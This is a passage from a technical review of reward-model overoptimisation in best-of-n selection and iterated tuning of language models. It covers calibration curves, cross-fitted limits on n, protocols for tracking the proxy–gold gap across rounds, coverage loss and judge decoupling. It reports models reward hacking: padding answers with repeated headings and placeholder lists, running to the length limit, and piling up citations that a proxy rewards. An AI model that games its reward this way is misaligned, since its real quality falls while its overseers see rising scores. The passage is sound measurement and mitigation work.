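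The wrong programs at the top of the ranking were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to parse, include documentation and come with an explanation. Gui and colleagues do not claim that these features caused the high scores. The failures depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's top four programs were 13.0 points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. An n that is safe for one base policy may therefore be harmful for another.

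These results are encouraging for ordinary best-of-n, but they cover only answers from small models released in 2024, tasks with checkable answers, and n up to 32. A gold score that peaked at n = 147, as in the example of the law above, would still be rising at n = 32. This may partly explain why falls are rare here but routine in the 2022 experiment, which also used much smaller proxies.

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with larger pools of 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a fixed gold model, with 25% label noise in some runs. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell. When a proxy disagreed with the gold score throughout, it was best not to select at all.

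#### A fall caused by the input format

Gui and colleagues also built larger pools, with 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Four reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, no fall in the gold score was clear enough to rule out chance.

The exception was Tulu-3 8B when it scored the MATH-500 answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256 (interval 3.2 to 8.8). On the calibration curve, the top 1% of answers were 5.4 points more accurate than average when the reward model was given the question, but 3.1 points less accurate than average when it was not.

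The gold score clearly fell as n grew when the researchers removed the question and moved the answer into the user's message. The clear fall disappeared when they kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with the words "[Question omitted]". The unfamiliar format may therefore have mattered as much as the missing question. A developer who sees a fall should check how the scoring code formats its input before replacing the reward model.

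### Setting a limit on n

When the calibration curve turns down, the simplest remedy is to use a smaller n. Gui and colleagues choose it by cross-fitting:

1. Split the prompts into two halves.
2. On the first half, compare the average gold score of the top four answers with that of all 32.
3. If the top four are worse, choose the n from 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 32 with the highest gold score on this half. Otherwise, keep n = 32.
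4. On the second half, measure how much better the chosen n does than n = 32.
5. Swap the halves and average the two results.

Across all 65 combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 points compared with n = 32. Nearly all of this came from the six programming cases in the table, where the average gain was 9.2 points. Most of the others kept n = 32 and so gained nothing.

An alternative is to keep all the candidates but select less strictly. Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, with a probability that increases with its proxy score. Gui and colleagues tested a version based on ranks, which also gained 9.2 points in the six cases. But it needs all 32 answers for every prompt, while a limit of 1 or 2 avoids most of the sampling. Softer selection is more attractive when the proxy is unreliable only for the very top answers. In a test by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy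 matched gold except in the top 5% of answers, where it reversed the relation. Well-tuned soft selection beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from roughly n = 50.

Checking the top answers was not clearly better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit would help. Given one case where a limit helped and one where it did not, the check on the top answers identified the right one about 98% of the time, and ranking accuracy about 97%. So developers who already know that their proxy ranks answers poorly on a task have most of the warning they need. The calibration curve also indicates which values of n are at risk.

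### Why no pool covers a larger n

A limit of this kind is only valid up to the size of the pool. Take the earlier example of a flaw in one answer in 10,000, and suppose that it makes the answer worthless but gives it the highest proxy score. The chance that n candidates include at least one such answer is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

This chance is 2.5% at n = 256 and 63% at n = 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove that the flaw can't change the average gold score by more than this chance times the range of the gold score. With a gold score between 0 and 1, the loss at n = 256 is at most 0.025, which could easily be smaller than the error bars. At n = 10,000, best-of-n would return a worthless answer most of the time. The same argument works for a pool of any size, because a flaw can always be rare enough to have almost no effect within it.

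Reading the winners can reveal some flaws before they affect the curve. With 500 prompts and 256 answers to each, about 13 answers would have the one-in-10,000 flaw, and nearly all of them would win their pools. A flaw that occurs in one answer per million would probably not appear.

The law from the 2022 experiment predicted gold scores at 60 times the largest n used to choose it, but it may not extrapolate as well for other reward models. The formula must also fail eventually for any gold score with a minimum, because αd − βd² falls without limit. It is still useful for guessing where the gold score might peak and how large a pool to collect. Before using n = 1,000, a developer should measure the gold score at that n, which takes at least 1,000 answers per prompt and preferably about 4,000.

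## Following the gap through rounds of selection and tuning

Few developers would sample 1,000 answers to every query, but repeated rounds of selection and tuning can reach the same strength of selection with a small n. Suppose a developer keeps the best of 4 answers to each prompt, and the tuned model learns to imitate those answers perfectly. One sample from the tuned model is then equivalent to the best of 4 from the base model. The best of 4 samples from the tuned model is equivalent to the best of 16 from the base model, and after k rounds a single sample matches the best of 4^k.

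The law that Gao and colleagues fitted for best-of-n, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 as before, then gives:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent n | Gold gain of an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.88 |

Six rounds take only 24 samples per training prompt, so a developer can pass the peak without ever running a large best-of-n.

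Real models imitate the winners imperfectly. A tuned model may learn only part of what distinguishes them from other answers, or may exaggerate the difference. If winners tend to be slightly longer, for example, the model may start to write answers longer than any in the pool. The base policy's curve is therefore only a rough guide to later rounds, and the developer has to measure the proxy and gold scores again after each round.

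### Llama 2 and ReST

Lambert describes rejection sampling as one of the most widely used but least documented methods of preference tuning, with no standard implementation. Two recipes from 2023 show how much the details can vary.

*Llama 2* (2023), the report on Meta's chat models, describes five successive versions, V1 to V5. Meta used only rejection sampling up to V4, then added reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation) on top of the rejection-sampled model. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the candidates, and Meta trained the smaller models on the answers selected from them. This makes the gap harder to interpret for a smaller model, because imitating a stronger model can raise both scores even if selection has no effect. Tuning a copy of the small model on randomly chosen answers from the large one would show how much of the gain comes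 from imitation alone.

ReST (Reinforced Self-Training) separates sampling from tuning. In a "Grow" step, the model generates a large set of answers, which several "Improve" steps then use for tuning. According to *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024), ReST improved machine translation on both automated metrics and human evaluation. It is reassuring that both scores rose, but the gap between them can widen even when they do. The model also changes with every Improve step, although the training answers stay the same, so a developer needs fresh test answers after each Improve step, not just after each Grow step.

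### What tuning does to the earlier measurements

A pool of answers from the base policy doesn't show what the tuned model writes. Each round of tuning needs new answers and new gold scores, so the developer loses the main advantage of a pool in best-of-n, which is reusing the same scored answers.

The best-of-n formula for KL divergence now covers only part of the distance. If the developer selects among n answers from the current model, the winners' divergence from the base policy has two parts:

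KL(winners from base) = KL(winners from current model) + average of log(p_current / p_base)

Here p_current and p_base are the probabilities that the current model and the base policy assign to a winning answer, and we average over winners. The first part is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, but this formula does not bound the second part. For ordinary answers from the tuned model, only the second part remains, averaged over those answers.

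Even a correct KL value can be misleading, because a model can drift in ways that affect neither score. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence. The curves still differed, in that reinforcement learning needed a larger proxy gain at first to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. Plotting G against P is therefore a sensible default when a project combines several tuning methods.

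Tuning can also damage a third property, calibration. If the tuned model perfectly imitated the selected answers, tuning would change how often each proxy score occurs, but answers with a given score would be the same mixture as before, so their average gold score wouldn't change. Real tuning can change the answers that get a given score, and therefore their average gold score.

In the earlier example of pure noise, the correlation is 0.7 and both scores have a spread of 1, so the winners of best-of-16 average 1.77 on the proxy and 1.24 on gold. If one round of tuning on such winners raises the proxy score of the model's ordinary answers by 1.2, the base policy's calibration predicts a gold gain of 0.84. If the measured gold gain is only 0.5, the gap is 0.7, and noise in the proxy explains 0.36 of it. The other 0.34 appeared during tuning and means that answers with a given proxy score are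 now worse than they were before tuning.

### A protocol for several rounds

1. Choose a few hundred held-out prompts before the first round and use the same ones throughout. Neither these prompts nor close paraphrases of them should enter the tuning data.
2. Freeze the gold score. For a model judge, this means the model version, the instructions and the sampling settings. Score about 100 of the base policy's answers again in every round. If their average moves by more than chance allows, the judge has changed.
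3. Keep a copy of the first-round proxy and score every later model with it, even if a retrained proxy takes over the selection.
4. Sample ordinary answers from every version of the model with the same settings.
5. Score both ordinary answers and the winners that the current proxy would select.
6. Subtract the base policy's averages from every score, in every round.
7. Save all the answers, so that a better gold score can be applied to the whole history later.

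Step 4 matters because the best settings for selection may change. In *Llama 2*, the best temperature, which controls how much samples vary, shifted during tuning. For a tuned model, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 answers. A developer who raises the temperature for selection should record the winners at the new setting but keep the old one for ordinary answers. Otherwise, a change in scores could come from the model, the temperature or both.

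#### The first proxy as a fixed yardstick

Retraining the proxy on newer answers is a common way to keep it accurate, but gaps measured before and after retraining aren't directly comparable. Suppose the model after round 3 has gained 0.7 on gold, 1.5 on the first proxy and 0.9 on a retrained one. The gap is 0.8 with the first proxy and 0.2 with the retrained one. A chart that switches proxies at round 3 would show a sudden improvement, even though both gaps describe the same answers.

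The developer can compare the first proxy's gap across rounds and use the current proxy's gap to judge how far to trust the current selection. To compute the current proxy's gap, the developer also has to score the base policy's answers with that proxy.

Once a new proxy replaces the old one, the model no longer trains against the old proxy, whose score may fall simply because the new proxy has corrected one of its mistakes. The proxy currently in use is then the better basis for judging strict overoptimisation.

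#### Ordinary answers and winners

The model's ordinary answers reflect what it has learned so far, and the next round will train it on the winners. If ordinary answers have a gold gain of 0.45 and the winners 0.70, selection is still finding better answers. If the winners have only 0.40, the next round will train the model on answers worse than its typical ones, even though the model is still well above the base policy. If the two are equal, the gold score may level off for any of several reasons.

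Measuring both takes few gold scores. With 300 prompts and 16 answers to each, the developer can label just the first answer and the winner for each prompt. The first answer is also the winner one time in 16, so a round takes about 580 gold scores.

### How recentring hides the gap

Comparing each round only with the one before it can be misleading, even though the question after every round is whether the latest tuning helped. The invented example below shows why. All scores are gains over the base policy, except in the last column, where both scores are reset to zero at the start of each round.

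| Round | Proxy | Gold | Gap from the base policy | Gap with resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

The gap seems to settle at 0.30 when its baseline is reset each round, but measured from the base policy, it has reached 1.20 and is still growing by 0.30 a round.

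Resetting also makes a slow decline in the gold score hard to see. With one ordinary answer to each of 300 prompts, and a standard deviation of 0.8 in gold scores between answers to the same prompt, the difference between any two models has a standard error of about 0.07. The gold score drops by 0.05 in round 4 and by a further 0.10 in round 5, and neither drop is clear on its own. Comparing rounds 3 and 5 directly gives a drop of 0.15 with the same standard error. This is still not conclusive, particularly if the developer chose round 3 because it had the highest score, but it is enough reason to label more answers before continuing.

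Rescaling in each round adds a further distortion. If tuning halves the spread of proxy scores among the model's answers, dividing by the current spread makes the same proxy gain look twice as large.

Some training methods recentre and rescale rewards automatically. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Yang and colleagues used, takes the rewards for several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average and divides by their spread. This does not affect a record of the raw scores, but the adjusted rewards average zero at every step, however far the model has moved.

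### Retraining the proxy between rounds

Gao and colleagues used their law for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d), to predict what happens when developers train a new reward model on fresh human feedback in each round. They divided a total distance d into k iterations that each cover d/k. Each iteration then adds

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)),

and k of them add up to

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

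The gold score is βd log k higher than after one long run over the same distance. The α term doesn't change, so iteration doesn't reduce the effect of ordinary noise in the proxy. It only reduces the part of the loss that grows as the model moves away from where it started.

The prediction assumes that the coefficients α and β stay the same in every iteration and that the distances d = √KL add up from one iteration to the next. Together, these assumptions mean that optimisation starts afresh with each new proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run peaks at d = 4.5 with a gold gain of 1.8. Four iterations would multiply both figures by four, and 40 iterations would multiply them by 40. Gao and colleagues therefore expect the formula to hold only up to some maximum number of iterations, k. They also expect it to fail when each iteration covers too short a distance.

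Selection-based tuning breaks the second assumption if the proxy stays the same. With perfect imitation, one round of best-of-4 covers d = 0.80, but four rounds reach 2.13, not four times the single-round distance (3.19). More importantly, the predicted benefit comes from the new feedback, so dividing a run into rounds without retraining the proxy only makes it a longer run against the same errors.

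#### Four iterations with fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the idea of retraining directly. They used reinforcement learning, not selection, so their results apply to selection-based tuning only by analogy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold score and also supplied the preference labels. Each iteration had three steps:

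1. The current policy, a model with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better one.
2. A proxy with 70 million parameters learned from these labels. (Some runs used 160 million.)
3. The policy trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps, both models scored its answers to 2,000 held-out instructions.

Wolf and colleagues ran four iterations and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds. In the main configuration, they trained the proxy on all the labels collected so far and reset the policy to its original weights at the start of each iteration. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each iteration and the gold score improved, although most methods gained little after the third. In the first iteration, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and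 ended below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive at the same divergence, but some overoptimisation remained in every configuration.

The choice of training data for the proxy made a clear difference:

- Combining all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.
- Sampling from all the rounds, while keeping the total fixed, closed the gap more slowly.
- Using only the newest labels closed it most slowly, but was still much better than stopping after one iteration.

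In the last result, the number of labels stayed at 1,000, so fresh answers seem to help even without more data. Quantity probably matters too, since the best method had four times as many labels by the end. In the 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The threshold may be different for other models and data, but the first proxy in the newer study could have been unusually weak. If so, a developer with a good first proxy should expect a smaller improvement.

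Combining reward models was less effective than combining the labels they were trained on. With the smaller proxies, neither averaging the scores of successive reward models nor averaging their weights clearly beat using the latest model. With the larger proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to combining all the labels.

#### Starting again or carrying on

The policy's starting point mattered at least as much. Restarting from the original weights each iteration was most reliable. A policy that continued from its latest weights overoptimised again in the second iteration and did not recover. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth iterations, even though a policy that restarted each time improved with proxies trained on data sampled in the same way. Starting from a mixture of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average,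 but seeds that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

This makes the narrowing gap less reassuring. The gap narrowed across four separate runs that began at the same place and used progressively better proxies, whereas a developer who keeps tuning the latest model is closer to the configuration that failed. Wolf and colleagues attribute part of the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which left later iterations with little to improve.

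The gold model also labelled the training data, so retraining could narrow the gap without correcting any mistakes that gold itself made.

Average scores can hide some of the remaining disagreement. Wolf and colleagues also compared the whole distributions of proxy and gold scores, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. In every iteration, the distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence, fastest in the first. Before the comparison, they scaled both sets of scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Repeating this scaling at every checkpoint would remove any drift in the averages.

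### A long run against one rubric

By contrast, Yang and colleagues kept both the judge and the rubrics fixed. In the medical run described earlier, the gold score fell only about three points from its peak near step 240, while the plain difference P − G grew by 15 points, from 29 to 44.

A second run on science questions gives much stronger evidence of a decline. Its gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% at step 600. By then the model was filling its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and late in training every answer reached the length limit.

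Scoring individual criteria shows where the gap comes from. At step 600 of the medical run, the proxy judge marked 87.7% of the criteria for good content as met, and the gold judge marked 48.7%. This 39.0-point gap is the 41.5% of criteria that only the proxy accepted minus the 2.5% that only the gold judge accepted. If the proxy erred at random in both directions, the 2.5% would be much larger. A developer with a rubric can repeat this breakdown in every round and read the criteria on which proxy-only acceptance grows.

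Yang and colleagues then tried leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no shortcut would earn a reward every time. They still evaluated every model with the full rubric, which again kept the measure fixed. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the gold score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The peak scores hardly changed, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline.

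A smaller gap did not always mean better answers. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, leaving out about 30% of the criteria raised the medical gold score from 16.3% to 18.0%, but it also widened the gap slightly, from 50.0 to 50.7 points.

Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. In one of the few settings with a repeat, two runs with the same recipe had average gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%. This 3.1-point difference is as large as the whole decline on the medical questions, so that decline may not reappear at the same size or step in another run. The 22-point decline on science is much harder to attribute to chance. For selection-based tuning, too, the only way to learn how much the curve varies between runs is to repeat the whole sequence of rounds with a new random seed. Adding held-out prompts only makes the measurement of one run more precise.

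### The same failure without tuning

When a gold score falls over several rounds, tuning isn't necessarily the cause. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, found a similar decline when selecting from fixed pools. The task was to write a program that finds short recurring patterns in DNA. The proxy was an easy-to-run benchmark of 15 synthetic datasets. The gold score came from 53 real genomic datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

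The same language model wrote two pools of programs, producing each program in a single attempt without feedback. Smith drew N programs at random from a pool, picked the one with the highest proxy score, looked up its gold score and repeated this 5,000 times for each N. In the pool of 114 programs, the average gold score of the selected program fell as N grew. In the other pool, with 83 scored programs, it rose and then levelled off.

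One bad program, which had the highest proxy score in its pool, caused the decline. A draw of 15 programs includes it 13% of the time, and a draw of 57 includes it half the time. The experiment therefore shows that selection alone can produce the failure, but it provides almost no evidence about how often this happens. In the terms used for answer pools, the 114 programs amount to a single prompt, even with 5,000 repeated draws from them.

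Smith also ran loops in which a model with fixed weights repeatedly revised its program in response to the proxy score. In one loop, the gold score rose from 0.816 early on to 0.844 midway, then fell to 0.699 by the end, while the proxy score kept improving. In a related set of searches, the program with the best gold score, 0.882, came from a run whose proxy score peaked at only 0.836. Other runs pushed the proxy score to about 1.0, but their programs scored around 0.6 on gold or found no patterns at all in real data. Developers should therefore keep the model from every round, because the last one may not be the best.

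The base policy's answer pool helps separate the effects of selection and tuning. The developer finds the n at which best-of-n from the base policy has the same P as the tuned model's ordinary answers, then compares the two values of G. If they agree within their error bars, selection on the proxy is enough to explain the gap, including any decline in G. If the tuned model has the lower gold score, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison of early reinforcement learning with best-of-n, tuning has caused a further loss. The comparison only works while the tuned model's P is within the range the pool covers. With n = 4 in each round and a pool of 256 answers, a model that perfectly imitated the selected answers would reach the end of that range after four rounds.

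## Why the gold score can level off

A gold score often levels off without falling. The formula for the gold gain, G = i(n) × ρ × gold spread, narrows down the reasons. It describes one round of selection from the current model, so in later rounds ρ and the gold spread must be measured on the tuned model's current answers. The gold score stops rising if those answers barely differ in quality, if the proxy no longer ranks them by quality, or if one of the scores has reached the top of its scale.

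Some plateaus appear only because of the choice of horizontal axis. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.7, the gold curve looks flat by n = 256 when plotted against n, but it is nearly straight when plotted against the square root of the KL divergence.

When a plateau is real, the two gain formulas also predict the gap. The table shows how much another round of best-of-4 would add if the model imitated the winners perfectly. The spreads are measured in fixed units set on the base policy.

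| State of the current answers | Proxy spread | Gold spread | Correlation | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection still works | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Coverage loss | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Judge decoupling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.03 | 0 | 1.03 |
| Gold score at its ceiling | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Proxy score at its ceiling | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

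The gap between the proxy and gold scores stops growing when there is coverage loss or the proxy score reaches its ceiling. It grows fastest when there is judge decoupling or the gold score reaches its ceiling, even though the answers don't get worse in either case.

### Coverage loss

Tuning on winners makes a model's answers more alike. Suppose a model solves a problem by four methods, A to D, equally often. The proxy scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and the gold scores are 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. Method C is the best, but the proxy prefers A and B. With perfect imitation of the best of 4 answers, the rounds go as follows:

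| Rounds | Share using A | Share using C | P | G | Gap | Chance that 4 samples include C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68% |
| 1 | 68% | 6% | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 21% |
| 2 | 99% | 0.002% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.006% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | almost 0 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.25 | almost 0 |

Both scores level off after the second round because nearly every answer uses method A, which leaves little to select between. Replacing the proxy with one that ranks the methods correctly would have helped at the start, but now almost no answers using method C are left to select.

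A common measure of this loss is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Tuning can raise pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, while lowering pass@k for larger k. In the example, the average answer improves but the best method disappears.

#### A measure of coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much any selection method can achieve with a given model and an imperfect proxy. Their result depends on how often the model already produces the answers one would like it to give. For a target distribution of good answers, they define the coverage coefficient as

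C = average of (target probability / base policy probability), over answers from the target.

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the target consists of the model's own answers that use method C, the coefficient is 1 divided by their share of all the model's answers. In the example, it starts at 4, rises to 17 after one round and passes 65,000 after two.

For gold scores between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the target's average gold score by at most roughly

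C × log(1/ε)/n + ε√n,

ignoring constant factors and provided that n is large enough relative to C. Here ε is the proxy's typical error on base-policy answers, measured as the square root of the average squared error. The first part shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second part grows, because selection favours answers that the proxy overrates.

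The √n comes from the coverage coefficient of best-of-n itself, which is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, when its winners are the target. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the proxy's error among the winners is at most ε times the square root of that coefficient. At n = 64, the winners' average error can therefore be up to 5.7 times the typical error on ordinary answers, though an ordinary proxy may do much better than this worst case.

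Balancing the two parts gives the best n. If coverage gets 100 times worse, the best n rises about 22-fold and the guaranteed upper limit on the shortfall becomes nearly five times as large. No other selection method avoids the problem entirely. For any method, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the shortfall is at least ε√C/4, which is 0.25 when ε = 0.1 and C = 100.

In one experiment, best-of-n selected from 8,192 candidates generated by Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using each of four reward models. On GSM8K, the change in accuracy relative to the base policy ranged from −5.6% to +13.1%, depending on the reward model. The base policy was the same each time, so its coverage cannot explain the difference.

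They also tested a selection method that produces a plateau on purpose. It discards answers that score below a threshold and picks one of the rest at random, with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. As the number of samples grows, the choice approaches a fixed distribution, so both the proxy and gold scores level off. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, this method gained 0.9% while best-of-n lost 5.6%, although in many other comparisons the difference was within the margin of error. A developer who uses a method like this should expect flat scores even if the model still produces a wide range of answers.

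#### Does tuning always narrow the answers?

The coverage results describe a fixed model. Whether tuning narrows the range of a model's answers depends on what the model learns from. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small models on human survey responses and on human solutions to programming problems. They measured diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For answers that are rarely identical, they used average similarity instead.

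Before tuning, three of the four models had collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those in the human survey data. On the programming problems, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too varied. With enough training data, the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily make answers more alike.

In selection-based tuning, however, the model learns from winning answers, which are already less varied than ordinary ones. In the example with four methods, two ordinary answers use the same method 25% of the time, and two winners do so 54% of the time. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of a model and its training distribution differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. A model that imitates the winners closely must therefore lose variety too. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, two of the tuned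 model's answers must use the same method at least 44% of the time.

Keeping one winner per prompt could narrow the range of answers further, because the model is then trained on only one way to answer each question. A proxy that gives ordinary answers higher scores would add to this narrowing. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Skobelev and colleagues, found that annotators tend to prefer answers that are already likely under the base model, even when the answers are equally correct.

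Measurements of how preference tuning affects diversity are mixed. According to the same review, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less diverse but made no meaningful difference to diversity in instruction following. Karouzos and colleagues (2026) found that some model families lose most of their diversity in supervised fine-tuning and others in DPO. These studies make coverage loss plausible, but they don't give a rate that a developer could apply to rounds of best-of-4. Wolf and colleagues, who blamed a loss of variety for their failed later iterations, worked in a setting closer to this one, though they used reinforcement learning.

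Coverage loss doesn't always stop the gap from growing. If all the answers use the same method but vary in style, and the proxy rewards style, the gold spread is near zero but the proxy spread is not. The proxy score then keeps rising while the gold score stays flat, as it would with judge decoupling.

### Judge decoupling

With judge decoupling, the current answers still vary in quality, but the proxy's ranking of them is unrelated to quality. Each round raises the proxy score and leaves the gold score unchanged, so the gap grows by as much as the proxy score rises.

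Suppose that a proxy rewards answers for citing sources, and that only careful answers from the base policy cite them. The proxy then ranks the base policy's answers well. After several rounds of tuning, every answer cites sources, and the proxy gives the highest scores to those with the most citations. The gold score levels off if the extra citations neither help nor hurt, and falls if they crowd out useful content.

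#### A lower correlation does not always mean a worse proxy

Some loss of correlation follows from selection alone. In the earlier example of pure noise, perfect imitation of the best of 4 answers changes the numbers like this:

| Rounds | Proxy spread | Gold spread | Within-prompt correlation | Slope of gold on proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
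| 2 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The proxy hasn't changed, and an extra point of proxy score still predicts an extra 0.7 points of gold score. The correlation falls because tuning has removed much of the variation that the proxy detects but not the variation it misses. The slope therefore better indicates whether the proxy's ranking has failed than the correlation does. It drops to zero if higher proxy scores no longer predict better answers.

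#### Proxies that once worked and proxies that never did

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) draws a similar distinction in its definition of reward hacking. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and optimising the proxy must lower the true reward below the base policy's level. Without the first condition, the definition would also cover failures caused by using the negative of the true reward as the proxy, which nobody would have thought sensible.

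One example from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward rises as total commuting time falls. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When they trained the cars to maximise average speed, this correlation no longer held, and the true reward fell below its starting level. They found the same pattern in simulations of a pandemic and of blood glucose control, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

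Their threshold for the true reward is more lenient than the one for strict overoptimisation. If the gold gain rises to 0.6 and then drops to 0.3, continued selection has made the answers worse, but they are still better than the base policy's, so this isn't reward hacking in their sense. A gold gain that levels off above zero meets neither definition.

For best-of-n, the correlation in the first condition must also hold among responses to the same prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it across all the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes, so a proxy could meet the condition only because it tracks how easy each prompt is. If the gold score then stays flat from the first round, the cause is not a loss of correlation, because the proxy and gold scores were never correlated within prompts.

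#### An overall correlation of 0.47

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured how misleading an overall correlation can be. The experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg treats the gold scores, which came with the dataset, as a stand-in for quality.

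The correlation between GPT-5's scores and the gold scores was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 within prompts. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and 81% of the variation in the gold scores, came from differences between prompts, which don't affect selection.

Selecting by GPT-5's score captured 21.0% of the possible gain, which is the improvement over a random choice that selecting by the gold score would have achieved. The share is this low because, under the gain formula, selecting by the proxy multiplies the possible gain by ρ, the within-prompt correlation. This predicts a share of about 27%, whereas the overall correlation would suggest 47%.

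Landesberg also tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The captured share is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, although the scores are far from normally distributed. GPT-5, for example, used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of same-prompt pairs.

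When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly instead, ties nearly disappeared. The captured share in best-of-2 rose from 21% to 61%, partly because some pairs were deliberately easy. But in best-of-4, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. With GPT-4.1-mini, the captured share dropped from 26% to 12%. Rescaling the scores without changing their order improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the captured share almost unchanged.

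These judges ranked answers poorly from the start. The answers mostly came from different models or system prompts, and Landesberg didn't tune any model on the winning answers. In a small test with four answers per prompt from a single model, selection captured only 2% of the possible gain, but this figure is very uncertain because the test used only 24 prompts.

#### When only good answers are left

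The same experiment suggests another way a gold score can level off. The dataset also contained a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, but the main analysis left these answers out. Among pairs in which neither score was tied, GPT-5 preferred the better answer 98% of the time when the other was the unhelpful one, but only 68% of the time when both came from ordinary models. Including the unhelpful answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the captured share from 21% to 67%.

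A judge may look excellent if the base policy sometimes writes very bad answers. The first round or two of tuning removes most of those answers, and the judge then has to choose among good ones, which it does badly. The gold score levels off even though the judge would still rank the original answers as well as before. Retraining the judge on ordinary comparisons from the base policy may not help much, because it needs comparisons between good answers.

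#### Correlation during training

Sahoo and Shenk tracked the correlation throughout their training run on legal questions, using a moving window of 128 rewards (about 16 prompts with eight answers each). It stayed near zero, often dipped below, and ended at −0.02. They interpret this as evidence that the proxy had stopped tracking correctness. However, if the proxy had ranked answers well at first and then failed, the correlation would have started clearly positive. Their proxy, a count of citations, jargon and words, shows little sign of ever having ranked answers by correctness.

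Each window mixes several prompts, so the measured correlation doesn't isolate the correlation within a prompt. The dips below zero also mean little, because a correlation computed from 128 independent pairs of unrelated scores typically differs from zero by about 0.09.

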